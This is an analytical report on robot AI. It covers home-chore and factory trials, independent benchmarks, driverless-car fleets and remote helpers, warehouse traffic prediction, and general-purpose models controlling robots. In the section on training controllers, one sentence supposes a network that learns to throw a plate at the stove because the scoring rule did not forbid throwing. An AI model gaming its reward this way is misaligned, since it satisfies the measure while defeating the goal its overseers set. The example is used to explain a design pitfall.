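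No single test chore made up more than 1.90% of Index, and 腾讯科技 takes this as a sign that the model didn't simply rehearse the test. But Index is so large that the model may still have learned from many hours of a chore such as towel folding. People record their daily activities with a phone app or wearable cameras, and the dataset grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At 1.90% of a single day's video, one chore would account for about 960 hours, nearly twice the data Figure used to train the whole first Helix.

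Figure's result also seems to conflict with Physical Intelligence's finding that human video helps only after varied training on robots. Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned from Index before Figure trained it on the chores. The two companies used vastly different amounts of human video, which may explain the conflict, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same robot.

Helix 2.5 seems better than earlier controllers at recovering from its mistakes. When the robot failed to grasp the last toy in one of Figure's videos, it tried again from another angle, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). It also walked round a bed to straighten a bad fold. The policies in LADDER, by contrast, often repeated a failed movement. However, Figure describes this improvement only in words and examples.

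In one video, a program took more than five minutes to fold four towels, or about 80 seconds each. Unassisted remote operators in tests by Zhou and colleagues needed at least 157 seconds per towel. The towels and standards differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a program can already fold faster than some people can by remote control.

### Robots on factory shifts

Figure's previous robot, Figure 02, loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding machine at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports totals of more than 90,000 parts loaded and 1,250 hours run over 11 months. BMW Group reports the same totals over ten months. Those totals work out to about one part every 50 seconds and three parts for each car.

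Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) says that two robots took part. Each robot loaded 72 parts an hour if the 1,250 hours are the sum of both robots' hours, or 36 if both robots worked for all 1,250 hours.

The 1,250 hours also equal 25 weeks of five ten-hour shifts, about half of the 11 months. Some of the remaining time went into preparation. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the robot was still practising outside production hours and that BMW expected it to start with short periods of live work. Repairs probably took some time too. Heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* reports that a circuit board in the forearm, which linked the main computer to the wrist motors, kept failing until Figure redesigned the connection to work without it.

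The totals are good evidence that a humanoid can do one physical job for months. They don't include how many parts the robot misplaced or how often a worker had to help, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. BMW Group is still working with Figure in Spartanburg, this time in assembly and logistics, which suggests that the pilot was not a disappointment.

In March 2026, humanoid robots spent three hours loading self-tapping nuts in Xiaomi's car factory. Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line* reports that they worked autonomously, kept up with the line's fastest pace of one cycle every 76 seconds, and succeeded on both sides of the part in 90.2% of attempts. Three hours at that pace is about 142 cycles, of which about 14 would have failed. Two robots took part in what the company called an internship, according to TechRepublic's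 *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026).

Four months later the success rate had risen from 90.2% to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to company figures reported by TechNode (2026). At 76 seconds a cycle, this meant a robot failed about once an hour instead of about every 13 minutes, but still twice as often as a person. The success rate reached 90% on each of two newer jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins.

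Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that the July report omits the cycle time, the uptime, the number of parts and the level of autonomy. The rise to 98% could therefore partly reflect slower work or more human help.

Siemens and the British company Humanoid reported a similar trial at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. A robot on wheels moved 60 containers an hour, with a success rate above 90%. At exactly 90% and one attempt a minute, it would fail about once every ten minutes. If a worker has to walk over each time, the robot saves much less labour.

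### Tests that someone else ran

All the factory and home results above come from companies with robots to sell or a factory to promote. Independent tests on real robots, such as PhAIL, give lower figures.

A Chinese robotics company and the AI platform Hugging Face opened RoboChallenge in October 2025. It tests controllers on 30 tabletop tasks with four types of robot, and each controller gets ten attempts per task. Participants run their models on their own computers, receive camera images over the internet and send back movement commands, so every entry also shows, on a small scale, software operating an existing robot from a distance.

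When RoboChallenge opened, the best controller was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained separately for each task, which completed 43% of its attempts. A version trained on all the tasks together completed 18%. In January 2026, Spirit v1.5, from a Chinese company, became the first to complete more than half, with 50.3%. These scores are months old in a field that moves quickly, and PhAIL and RoboChallenge use less polished versions of the controllers than a company would put on its own production line. The scores are better evidence of what a buyer could expect from a published model after ordinary training than of the best that anyone can achieve.

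### Why the factory figures are so much higher

| Test | What counts as one success | Success rate | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut loading, July 2026 | One loading cycle | 98% | Xiaomi, per TechNode |
| Moving containers | One container | Above 90% | Siemens and Humanoid |
| Three chores in 30 homes | Every toy, every towel or the whole bed | 56% | Figure, per Infobae |
| RoboChallenge, January 2026 | One complete tabletop task | 50% | The benchmark's organisers |
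| PhAIL | One item moved in time | 48.5% | Positronic Robotics |

Part of the gap between 98% and 56% comes from what the testers counted. Xiaomi's 98% is for a single cycle that takes about a minute, while Figure's 56% is an average for tidying whole rooms. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time at picking up a toy would collect 14 toys without a failure only 75% of the time (0.98^14). To tidy 56% of rooms, Figure's robots must have dealt with each toy successfully about 96% of the time, including retries, which is much closer to Xiaomi's rate.

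The rest of the gap has more to do with where the robots worked. In a factory, the same part arrives in nearly the same position thousands of times, so the training data covers almost everything the robot will encounter. Xiaomi could spend four months studying and correcting failures at one station. Figure's robots had not practiced in any of the 30 homes, so the beds, sofas and light were all new to them.

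In Figure's own comparison, its earlier model, Helix 02, reached about the same success rate as Helix 2.5 on the same chore, but only after Figure had collected twice as much task data in the place where it tested the robot. Training on Index now replaces much of that on-site training.

Factories also adapt to their robots. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A household is unlikely to do the same, and a robot that falls or drops a pan near a child could injure the child as well as fail at its task.

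The factory results are the better guide for an owner who can keep the job the same and spend months on it. Figure's 56% is a better guide to a one-off job in a place the controller has no data about, though it applies only to chores the robot has practised elsewhere. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) notes that Figure doesn't claim to have solved the general problem.

### Is data the limit?

The usual argument that robots lack data rather than computing power is based on Epoch AI's estimate of how little computation goes into training robot models. If robots needed only more computation, well-funded companies could buy it.

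However, low computation can have another cause. Training a network of this kind takes roughly

6 × N × D

calculations, where N is the number of weights and D the amount of training data. The total is small if data is scarce, but also if the network is small, and robot networks are small partly because they have to be fast. The larger half of Helix had only seven billion weights and still managed no more than nine updates a second on the robot's own processors. Epoch AI's estimate alone can't separate these two explanations.

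NVIDIA offers more direct evidence. When its researchers trained a controller on a small amount of human video, the controller soon began to overfit, which means that further training made it better at the recordings it had already processed and worse at new ones. More computation would not have helped. With larger datasets, the errors on new recordings kept falling. They followed the formula

L = a − b·log D

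almost perfectly, where L is the error in predicting movements, D is the hours of human video, and a and b are constants. The robot also completed more of its tasks.

Figure found a similar pattern. It trained four models of the same size on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and each doubling reduced the error in predicting a robot's movements. The company used the smaller runs to predict the error of the run with the most data before training it, and missed by 0.54% of the total change. This makes further gains from more data likely. However, Figure measured the error in predicted movements rather than the share of chores completed, and a small error at the wrong moment can still make a robot drop a towel.

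The formula also implies that each equal reduction in error requires another doubling of the data. If eight times the data brings a certain improvement, the same improvement again requires 64 times the original amount. Collecting that much data is feasible with people wearing cameras but not with teleoperated robots. A thousand operators working 40 hours a week would need more than a week to collect what Index gains in one day.

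Once data is that plentiful, computing power becomes a constraint too. According to 智东西, Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing for training its Helix models, which would make little sense if only a lack of data held robots back. Its comparison of 56% with 9% doesn't separate the effects of data and computing power, since the more successful controller had much more of both.

The claim that data is the limit is therefore best supported for unfamiliar places and objects, where three companies have found that more recordings, or more varied ones, help. It explains less about the last few percent at a factory station, where Xiaomi already had the right place and parts and still needed four months of work. The kind of data also matters. Xiaomi's nut-loading robot uses a separate model to refine its grip by touch, but phones and wearable cameras don't record force. Picking up toys, folding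 towels and spreading a duvet require little control of force, so fifty thousand more hours of video a day may help much less with pushing a plug into a socket the robot can't see than with those tasks.

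## Can one system run thousands of robots or cars at once?

People describe three different arrangements as one AI running many machines. In the first, each machine runs a copy of the same controller on its own processor and responds to its own sensors. The controller is software, so once it works on one machine, its owner can copy it to thousands more of the same type at almost no cost. In the second, a central planner gives each machine a job and a route, and the machine controls its own movements. In the third, a single model in a data centre receives the camera images from every machine and sends back commands for every movement.

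Copies of the controller that run on each machine need no connection while they work, and each new machine adds its own processor. But every machine must carry a computer powerful enough to run the controller.

A central planner needs little bandwidth. If a thousand robots each report their position, goal and load in 50 bytes ten times a second, they produce four megabits a second, about as much as one high-definition video. Coordinating the robots is the hard part. If each robot can choose among five actions, ten robots have nearly ten million combinations of next moves, and a thousand robots have a number with 699 digits. Planners can't check every combination, so they have to use shortcuts.

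A model in a data centre needs much more bandwidth and computing power. Three video streams from each of a thousand robots would come to about 12 gigabits a second. A neural network needs roughly two calculations per weight for each piece of input. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes working with DreamZero, a robot model with 14 billion weights that has to run in the cloud. If such a model processed 1,000 pieces of input ten times a second, each robot would need 280 trillion calculations a second. A thousand robots would need about 700 chips if each chip sustained 400 trillion calculations a second. When some robots are idle, the chips can serve others, which a processor inside a robot can't do.

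| | Copies on each machine | Central planner | One model in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A strong processor in every machine | Moderate, but grows quickly if the planner considers every combination | Hundreds of chips for a thousand robots |
| Bandwidth | Almost none during work | A few megabits a second for a thousand robots | Gigabits a second for a thousand robots |
| Coordination | Each machine avoids the others by itself | The planner's main job | Possible, but the model must be built for it |
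| If the connection fails | Machines can carry on or stop safely | Machines finish or stop, and get no new jobs | Every machine loses its controller |

Isola's comparison of Claude to a puppeteer describes the data-centre arrangement. Today's large fleets use the other two arrangements, often together. For example, each driverless taxi runs its own copy of the driving software, while a central system decides which passenger it collects.

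### Driverless cars in service

Driverless cars are the largest test of copied controllers in public places. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, leads in the United States. In February 2026 it had 3,000 cars, which each week drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides, or about 19 rides a day per car, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). By October the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000, according to a Semafor article cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Semafor attributes the plan for 20,000 cars to unnamed people.

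Waymo doesn't publish how many cars it has in each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists estimates by Bloomberg. On 1 September, Waymo offered driverless rides in 13 metropolitan areas. By those estimates, San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars in a service area of over 860 square kilometres, Los Angeles had more than 900 cars in over 310 square kilometres, and Phoenix had more than 500 cars in over 900 square kilometres. The estimates for the ten largest fleets add up to about 3,600 cars, which fits Semafor's total.

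Data from California's regulator give a more reliable count of rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, its busiest month there. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so total miles overstate how much useful work they do.

Tesla's figures need more care because the company runs several services with different amounts of human supervision. Its driver-assistance system, sold as "Full Self-Driving", requires a person to watch the road constantly. Miles driven with it show little about how a car would do alone, since the person may have prevented crashes. Tesla's Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with employees in the cars as monitors. In January 2026, Tesla started giving some rides without them, but SlashGear's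 *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* reports that another car seemed to follow with the monitor inside. A fleet run this way would save no labour, because each taxi would need a driver in a second car.

By August, Tesla's Austin fleet seemed to be driving without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By comparison, Waymo was already driving a million miles every two days in February.

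Baidu's Apollo Go is China's leading driverless taxi service and WeRide is a significant competitor, according to news reports quoted in Off the Kuff's *Tesla sort of removes safety monitors from its robotaxis*. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three cars, partly because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs, according to Human Progress. They have since relaxed this rule. The cars may therefore have needed fewer operators than the rule required.

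### How safe are the cars?

Waymo claims that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made the claim in a letter to US senator Edward Markey, whose office published it with replies from Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, and five others. Comparing the same areas matters because crash rates differ between city streets and motorways.

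This is Waymo's own calculation, but the company has to report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator and says it doesn't redact its descriptions of them, so outsiders can check its side of the comparison. The human side depends more on judgement, because an analyst has to decide which roads and drivers to compare with the cars. Still, moderate errors in the human figure wouldn't reverse a difference of 90%. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, the cars would still have 80% fewer serious crashes.

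Deaths alone are too rare for a firm comparison. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would cause between one and two deaths in 127 million miles, and about 0.01 in the one million miles Tesla has driven unsupervised. A million miles without a death is therefore almost no evidence of safety.

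### What remote helpers do

All seven companies that answered Markey have people who help their vehicles remotely. A Waymo car sends a request for help when a situation is unclear, and its software stays in control while it waits. The helper might check whether a passenger has left the car, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can accept or reject the suggestion. In one example Waymo published, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a helper responds.

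Tesla gives its helpers more control over the car. According to its reply to Markey, they can move a car forward or back a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but it said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

Delay matters much less for advice than for steering. The one-way delay is typically 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half of its helpers work. Like the remotely driven mining truck, a car in city traffic would move several metres before a correction arrived, so the software that avoids pedestrians has to run inside the car. A suggestion to go round a parked lorry is usually still useful a few seconds later.

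A helper's advice can also be wrong from the start. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a helper. Waymo and the other companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject one that would make it hit something, but it is less able to check a helper's answer about a scene it couldn't interpret itself.

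None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help, which Markey's office takes as a reason to doubt that the cars are truly autonomous. But Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can be getting. Its cars drive four million miles a week, and about 70 helpers are on duty at any time, for a total of 11,760 hours of work a week. Even if every helper were busy every minute, the cars would get one hour of help for every 340 miles, which is 17 hours of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour. People therefore can't be driving these cars remotely.

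### How many helpers a fleet needs

Waymo has 70 helpers on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. To fill 70 positions day and night with people who work 40 hours a week, a company needs about 294 employees, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. Waymo also says it brings hundreds of jobs to each city for mechanics, cleaners and others. Better driving software would not replace these workers.

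The average amount of help is easy to calculate. If n machines each need m minutes of help an hour, they keep

n × m / 60

helpers busy. For 1,000 machines that each need three minutes an hour, that is 50 helpers. But 50 would not be enough, because requests arrive irregularly. Whenever few machines ask for help, some helpers sit idle, and they can't use that time to work off a later rush. With exactly 50 helpers, the queue would tend to grow without limit.

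Suppose each machine makes one request an hour on average, at a random moment, and each request takes about three minutes. The standard formula for telephone call centres, known as Erlang C, then gives these results:

| Helpers on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | All, eventually | Grows without limit |
| 55 | 38% | 36 seconds |
| 60 | 12% | 18 seconds |

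So ten extra helpers eliminate most of the waiting. Small fleets need proportionally more spare staff. Ten machines with the same needs take up half of one helper's time on average, but it takes two helpers to reduce the share of requests that wait to about 10%. That is one helper for every five machines, compared with one for every 17 in the fleet of 1,000. A company's first few robots in a new line of work will therefore look more expensive to supervise, per robot, than a large fleet would be.

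Better software reduces the number of helpers needed. If the machines needed 30 seconds of help an hour instead of three minutes, 1,000 of them would keep only eight or nine helpers busy. Waymo says its cars' requests per mile have fallen substantially, but doesn't give the rate. Motional, another driverless car company, reports that getting round unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its helpers' interactions in 2022 and makes up about 6% now. These figures show that the software learned to handle one kind of problem, but because they are shares of all interactions, they don't show how much the total fell.

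Warehouse robots may have to work with less human help. Wulfmeier, a former Google DeepMind researcher who leads an AI laboratory at the robot company Nomagic, says that needing a person even once an hour often makes a robot uneconomic (Fortune, 2026). The call-centre calculation looks more favourable, with 60 people handling one request an hour from each of 1,000 robots, but it assumes that they can solve each problem through a screen in three minutes. A person who has to walk to the robot and pick up a fallen box takes longer, and if the robot feeds a conveyor, everything after it may stop in the meantime.

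### Amazon's million robots

Amazon says it has deployed more than a million robots at over 300 sites. Most of the types it describes carry things. Hercules lifts shelves weighing up to 1,250 pounds, Pegasus carries single packages, and Proteus moves carts through areas where people walk.

Each warehouse floor can plan its own traffic because robots in different warehouses can't block each other, so no single program has to coordinate a million robots. A million robots divided among 300 sites is about 3,300 per site. That is consistent with Amazon's remark, in Logistics Matters' *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, that simulating "a couple thousand robots" is difficult. Amazon's fleet is evidence that a planner can run thousands of robots on one floor, and that a company can repeat this at hundreds of sites.

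On each floor, a central coordinator tells robots what to fetch and where to take it. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes the floor as a network of points with permitted moves between them. A robot can go forward, turn, load, unload or wait. Robots can block each other when they need the same point. Two that meet head-on in a narrow aisle may each wait for the other to move, and a queue behind them can block the next aisle.

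A planner could avoid such jams if it had predictions of where they would form. Amazon says it doesn't have the computing time to simulate thousands of robots faster than real time, because its planning software already uses all that is available. DeepFleet is a set of neural networks that instead learn to predict the traffic, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. They learn from data on robots working in Amazon's warehouses.

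The researchers compared four designs. The most accurate considers one robot at a time, along with its 30 nearest neighbours and the floor and objects around it. It predicts that robot's next action from what robots did in similar situations. A simple program then moves each robot in turn, or makes it wait if another robot has already reserved the point ahead. Repeating these steps gives a forecast for the whole floor. Another design treats the floor as a picture in which every location is a pixel.

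The test used seven days of data from seven floors that the models had not trained on, with forecasts 60 seconds ahead. The robot-by-robot model has 97 million weights, and its predicted paths were on average 8.7 metres from the real ones. The picture model has 900 million weights and missed by 25 metres, and some of its predicted robots jumped across the floor. The researchers also measured congestion as the share of travel time that robots lose to one another,

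(t − t₀) / t,

where t is the actual travel time and t₀ is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. The robot-by-robot model's estimate of this share was off by 3.4% of its true value, and the picture model's by 187%.

The better result for the local view is encouraging for larger fleets. If a robot's next move depends mostly on what is near it, the planner doesn't have to consider every combination of moves on the floor. Doubling the number of robots only doubles the computing that the robot-by-robot model needs.

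Amazon says DeepFleet will cut its robots' travel time by 10%, but its announcement doesn't explain how it got this figure. The tests in the paper measure how well the models predict traffic, and the researchers describe improving the traffic as a later goal. The claim is plausible but ambitious. Suppose a 100-second trip includes 20 seconds of delay from congestion. If the route stays the same length, cutting the trip to 90 seconds means removing half of that delay.

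### When every machine fails together

The staffing calculation assumes that machines get into trouble independently, but copies of one program often make the same mistakes. If a new version misreads a certain road sign, every car running that version will misread it, while a human driver's bad habit affects only the car that person is driving.

Suppose each of 1,000 machines fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one machine fails a day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is roughly one in nine million. If all the failures have a common cause, all 1,000 machines fail together once every 1,000 days on average. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a low failure rate alone does not show that a fleet is safe from a mass failure. An operator can limit the damage by installing each new software version on a few machines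 first and keeping the old one ready. That works for faults that appear quickly, but not for those triggered only by a rare event.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across part of the city, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets as many of them sent requests for help at the same time. In the fleet of 1,000 machines with 60 helpers, normally only 12% of requests wait, and for less than half a minute. If all 1,000 machines made a three-minute request at once, the last would wait about 50 minutes. Stopped cars also block other cars, which then need help too.

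Hiring enough people for such a day would mean paying most of them to do nothing on every other day. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, told Markey that it watches how busy its helpers are and will take cars out of service or bring in more staff if necessary. This works for a gradual rise in requests, but it comes too late for cars already stuck at a dark crossing. Waymo has four centres that can take over one another's work if one fails, but this doesn't add helpers when the whole fleet needs them. The better remedy is for the car to handle the situation without asking for help.

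A lost connection affects the three arrangements differently. Aurora says its trucks can pull safely off a motorway if no helper responds. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without advice, when it may have asked for advice because it was in difficulty. The objection applies to a car stuck in an intersection, but much less to one driving normally when the network fails. The problem would be harder with a model in a data centre, because every machine it controlled would lose its controller at once. Each machine would need at least a simple program on board to bring it to a safe stop, and a humanoid's program would also have to keep it balanced.

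A central connection also gives an attacker a way in. Aurora designed its trucks so that neither employees nor intruders can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. A fleet controlled from a data centre can't have this protection, because it needs remote commands to move. Limits built into each machine, like those in the Model Hardware Standard's software drivers for laboratory equipment, could still block the most dangerous commands.

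### From driving to handling objects

Waymo's safety record is weak evidence about whether a learned controller can fold a shirt or plug in a cable. Driving is physical work, but a car touches only the road. It can keep half a metre from a parked van and measure the gap as it passes. A robot arm has to touch the things it works on, so it must manage force and alignment. A car's controller also handles only steering and speed, while an arm or a humanoid has many joints to control.

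Amazon's robots are closer to what a factory needs, but they mostly avoid the same difficulty. The Hercules robot drives under a shelf unit at a known position and lifts it. Taking a particular item off the shelf is a separate job that requires a hand or a suction cup.

Robots are also harder to help remotely than cars. A Waymo helper can solve a problem in seconds by drawing a path, because the car can already follow one. If a robot has failed three times to grasp a bag, telling it to try the left side may not be enough, and a person may have to operate the arm, which is much slower. Telexistence, whose robots restock drinks, has about one remote employee for every five shops. That figure counts everyone on the payroll, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 43 cars per helper on duty.

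Copying should work as well for arms as for cars if the arms are alike. A fleet can also speed up learning. Wulfmeier calls a controller that succeeds 80% of the time "basically useless" in a real warehouse, and doubts that simulation or teleoperated demonstrations can close the remaining gap at a reasonable cost. Nomagic collects data from robots that already work for its customers. A thousand robots running around the clock, each failing once an hour, produce 24,000 examples of failure a day, and a correction learned from one robot can go to all the others in the next update.

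## How can a general-purpose AI model control a robot?

A general-purpose model takes in text and images and produces text, so something has to turn its text into movement. To put a plate on a stove with an arm bolted to the kitchen counter, for example, the model can command each movement itself, write a control program, train a controller in simulation, or direct a controller that someone else has built.

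Under direct control, the model commands each movement. To put a plate on a stove, for example, it receives a camera picture, works out that the plate is ahead and to the left, and replies with seven numbers: three for how far the gripper should move, three for how it should turn, and one for opening or closing it. The robot arm makes that move, and the model receives a new picture. The task may take dozens of replies, and the arm waits for each one.

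The model could instead write a program that calls an image-recognition tool to find the plate's rim, calculates a grip, gets a path from a motion planner, closes the gripper and moves the arm to carry the plate over. A computer then runs the program at full speed without the model. Claude's script for QuEra's laser worked this way. If the plate slips and the program doesn't check for that, the attempt fails, and the model has to read the results and revise the code.

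To train a controller, the model writes a rule for scoring a simulated arm, with some points for touching the plate, more for lifting it and the most for leaving it on the stove. Reinforcement learning then trains a small neural network to move the arm. If the network learns to throw the plate at the stove because the rule didn't penalise throwing, the model has to change the rule and train again.

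A general-purpose model has the least to do when it can use a ready-made controller. For picking up a plate, this could be a vision-language-action model (VLA) that has already learned kitchen tasks. The general-purpose model tells the VLA to pick up the plate, checks the movements it proposes, and steps in if the gripper heads for a bowl instead. For a walking robot, this could be a gait controller that the general-purpose model steers.

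### One set of tests for all four methods

*Claude plays robotics*, published in July 2026, compared these methods on several robot bodies. Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies: six versions of Claude, two each of GPT and Gemini, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6+. All twelve predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The simplest systems the models controlled were a pendulum to balance, a hopping robot, and a pinball game that the researchers invented so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. The models also had to make a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped and G1 humanoid stand up and keep their balance, steer the quadruped through rooms and mazes, and do kitchen tasks with a simulated Franka arm. Most tests gave each model 35 attempts. The arm test gave each model 200, five for each of 40 tasks from a standard set called LIBERO.

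A kitchen task counted as a success only if the model completed it, but the researchers also recorded how often the gripper touched and grasped the right object. They combined the results for all the robot bodies, excluding the steering tests, into a single score. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest at 0.389 and Claude Opus 4 lowest at 0.115. The score averages very different kinds of results, so 0.389 doesn't mean that the model succeeded 39% of the time.

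### Commanding every movement

When the models controlled the arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. After each movement, each model received a picture and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but never the coordinates of an object.

A model can succeed at each step more often than not and still rarely finish the task. If a task has five steps that each succeed 56% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 5.5% of the time. The newer models got further before failing. Claude Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview, but it made more mistakes and corrections and finished fewer tasks.

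A pointing tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 successes in 50 attempts), and every other model improved too. The tool put a small red cross on the picture from the gripper's camera, and the model could move the cross to find out what object was under it and how far away that object was. Pictures coloured by distance or with each object labelled hardly helped, although they contain similar information.

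The pointing tool changed neither the arm nor its commands, so much of the difficulty lay in judging where things were. Berman and colleagues found the same difficulty with the quadruped, where a compass reading in degrees helped every model they tried it on. A real robot would need a depth camera and a recognition program to provide the pointing tool's output, and these make errors that a simulator doesn't.

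Newer models also interpret plain pictures better. When the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1, the older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. More time to reason and a long memory made little difference to the Claude models on the arm. When the researchers deleted all but the first ten and the most recent exchanges, only Opus 4.6 got significantly worse. The models seem to correct their last few movements without building an understanding of the whole attempt.

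### The speed gap

A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance. Without extra reasoning, the models issued one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so their speed would have to double eight or nine times to reach that rate. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were slower still at a high reasoning setting, typically taking 15 to 60 seconds per reply.

Distance also limits how quickly a remote model can respond. A signal in glass fibre travels about 2,400 kilometres in the 12 milliseconds between commands. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a model more than 1,200 kilometres from the robot couldn't respond to a reading in time, even if it computed instantly.

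Berman and colleagues removed the speed gap by pausing the simulator while the model worked on each reply. A paused test measures whether the model can choose the right command, and gives an upper limit on what the same model could do with a real robot, because a real robot can't be paused in the middle of a fall.

The results were still poor. Under direct control, Opus 4.6 kept the quadruped balanced but couldn't make it stand up. Newer models balanced the humanoid better when it started upright, but no model ever got it up from the floor, whether by commanding its joints, writing a program or training a controller. Faster models alone would therefore not be enough to control a humanoid's 29 joints.

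The researchers didn't pause the simulator for the arm, because a fixed arm can stay still until it gets a reply. The arm's success rate of up to 5.5% is therefore not inflated by pausing. But the work would be slow, because a reply to one or two pictures usually took 5 to 15 seconds. At that speed, a task with 100 movements would take between 8 and 25 minutes.

### Writing the program instead

A program can react hundreds of times a second even if the model that wrote it can't. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that balanced the quadruped for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to demonstrate stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote programs that were about as good, although they were much worse than the other three models at commanding the motors directly.

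Few models wrote a reliable balancing program on the first attempt. On this task, as on the pendulum and the pinball game, most newer models started about as badly as older ones but improved more after failed attempts. The simulator stood the robot back up after each attempt, whereas a real robot could fall every time a draft failed.

How well a model writes such programs depends heavily on the commands it can use. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with twelve models and seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, with 100 attempts per task at each level of help. At the highest level, a program can call ready-made commands, such as one that returns a good grip for a named object. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* explains that a single command of this kind can involve finding the object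 in the image, working out its depth, planning the grasp and calculating the joint angles.

The researchers removed this help in stages. They first replaced exact object positions with camera estimates, then replaced the ready-made commands with the basic tools behind them, and finally removed the examples of how to use those tools. Average success fell at each stage. With the least help, the best models succeeded in just over 30% of first attempts, 56 percentage points below the rate for programs written by people, according to the project's web page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*.

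That gap makes the models look worse than they are, because the models had to submit their first draft. Seven of the study's own researchers wrote the human programs, which averaged 88.5%, and tested and debugged them until they worked.

Fu and colleagues also built an agent that could revise its programs. After each run, a separate model described in words what had changed in the scene. The agent then wrote nine drafts, merged them into one, and reused helper functions from earlier successful programs. With only the basic tools, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. Giving the agent raw camera pictures made its results worse than giving it error messages alone, while written descriptions improved them. On the kitchen tasks, the newer Claude models did slightly better with pictures than with descriptions, but they were moving a gripper, not writing code, so the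 findings don't necessarily conflict.

The project's web page reports that this agent had an average success rate of 18% on 30 kitchen tasks altered from the ones the VLAs had learned, compared with 13% for the best VLA, Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The agent's lead came entirely from tasks with changed instructions, where it averaged 16% and π0.5 averaged less than 1%. When the researchers only swapped the positions of objects, π0.5 did better, with 25% to the agent's 20%.

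The same agent ran on two real robots. It found a lime under one of three cups, and it put the right numbered blocks in place to complete a sum. When it gripped an apple too high, a person pointed this out, and the next attempt worked. These are single examples without success rates. Fu and colleagues say that such programs remain unreliable for inserting and pouring, where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees and feels.

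### What exact positions are worth

Many successes in simulation come from models that are given the exact position of every object. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) gave this information to an ordinary Claude coding agent that used Opus 4.5. Their system, FAEA, wrote a script, ran it in a simulator, read the result and tried again until it succeeded or gave up. It found a working script for 84.9% of 120 LIBERO tasks, and for 85.7% and 96% of cases in two other task sets.

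The kitchen tasks that Mythos Preview mostly failed also came from LIBERO, but the difference between its 5.5% and FAEA's 84.9% can't be attributed to exact positions alone. FAEA also wrote programs instead of commanding each movement, received a perfect signal of success or failure from the simulator, and could retry without limit. The 84.9% is the share of tasks it eventually solved, however many attempts that took. With a limit of ten attempts, it solved 70.6%. Tsui and colleagues didn't run FAEA with cameras alone, so their results don't show how much the exact positions helped.

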